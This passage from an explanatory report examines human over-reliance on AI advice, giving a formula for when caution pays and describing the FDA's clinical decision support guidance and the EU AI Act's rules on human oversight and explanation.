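Highlighting paths in hard mazes and giving opposing reasons when trust was high did better. Accuracy rose in both cases, so the benefit outweighed the harm from any good advice that people rejected. Showing only evidence also passes this test in Jain and colleagues' main experiment, though not among their practised raters. Having people decide before they see the AI's advice fails the test in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, because it increased over-reliance.

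General caution can still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose accepting wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice. A person then improves on accepting everything if:

k × (1 − p) × share of wrong recommendations rejected > p × share of right recommendations rejected

If the AI is 80% accurate and k = 4, a person only has to be more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice, which the reader in the example easily does. A doctor deciding whether to accept an AI's advice to send a patient home might reasonably be cautious enough to use k = 4.

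### Rules that require reviewable reasons

Some regulators already treat the ability to review an AI's reasons as a safeguard. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that advises doctors. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an FDA document, explains which software these rules do not cover. The FDA issued the current version, which its website lists as final, on 29 January 2026 to replace one from three weeks earlier. The document interprets the law but is not itself legally binding.

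Under that law, advisory software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data.

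The exemption has limits. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly remains a device, however clear its explanations are. The FDA also excludes urgent decisions, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Commentary in the National Law Review warns that this exclusion could cover many health care settings.

The law's wording favours software that offers options over software that gives a single directive. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program could therefore recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history.

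Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can properly oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and lending. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

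The oversight requirements do not yet apply to these systems. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that this law postponed the obligations in the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. Those sections include Article 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers decisions that use systems classed as high-risk under the postponed sections, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

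Reasons that people can review are useful, but the experiments suggest they are not enough. The background information the FDA recommends can help a doctor judge how far to trust the software with a particular group of patients. For example, if the clinical studies included few older people, the doctor has a reason to be more careful with an 85-year-old. But this information is about the software's general reliability, so it may not reveal that an individual recommendation is wrong.

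A reason that a doctor can review may persuade the doctor without helping them check the answer. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, the AI cited a mole's asymmetry as a sign of melanoma, but the mole was harmless. Under Article 86, a rejected loan applicant could likewise receive a clear explanation that leaves out what drove the AI's output.

Regulators could supplement these rules by asking developers to test how often users reject the system's correct and incorrect recommendations, with and without the explanations, under realistic time pressure. Those rates, together with the system's accuracy, would show whether human review corrects more mistakes than it introduces.
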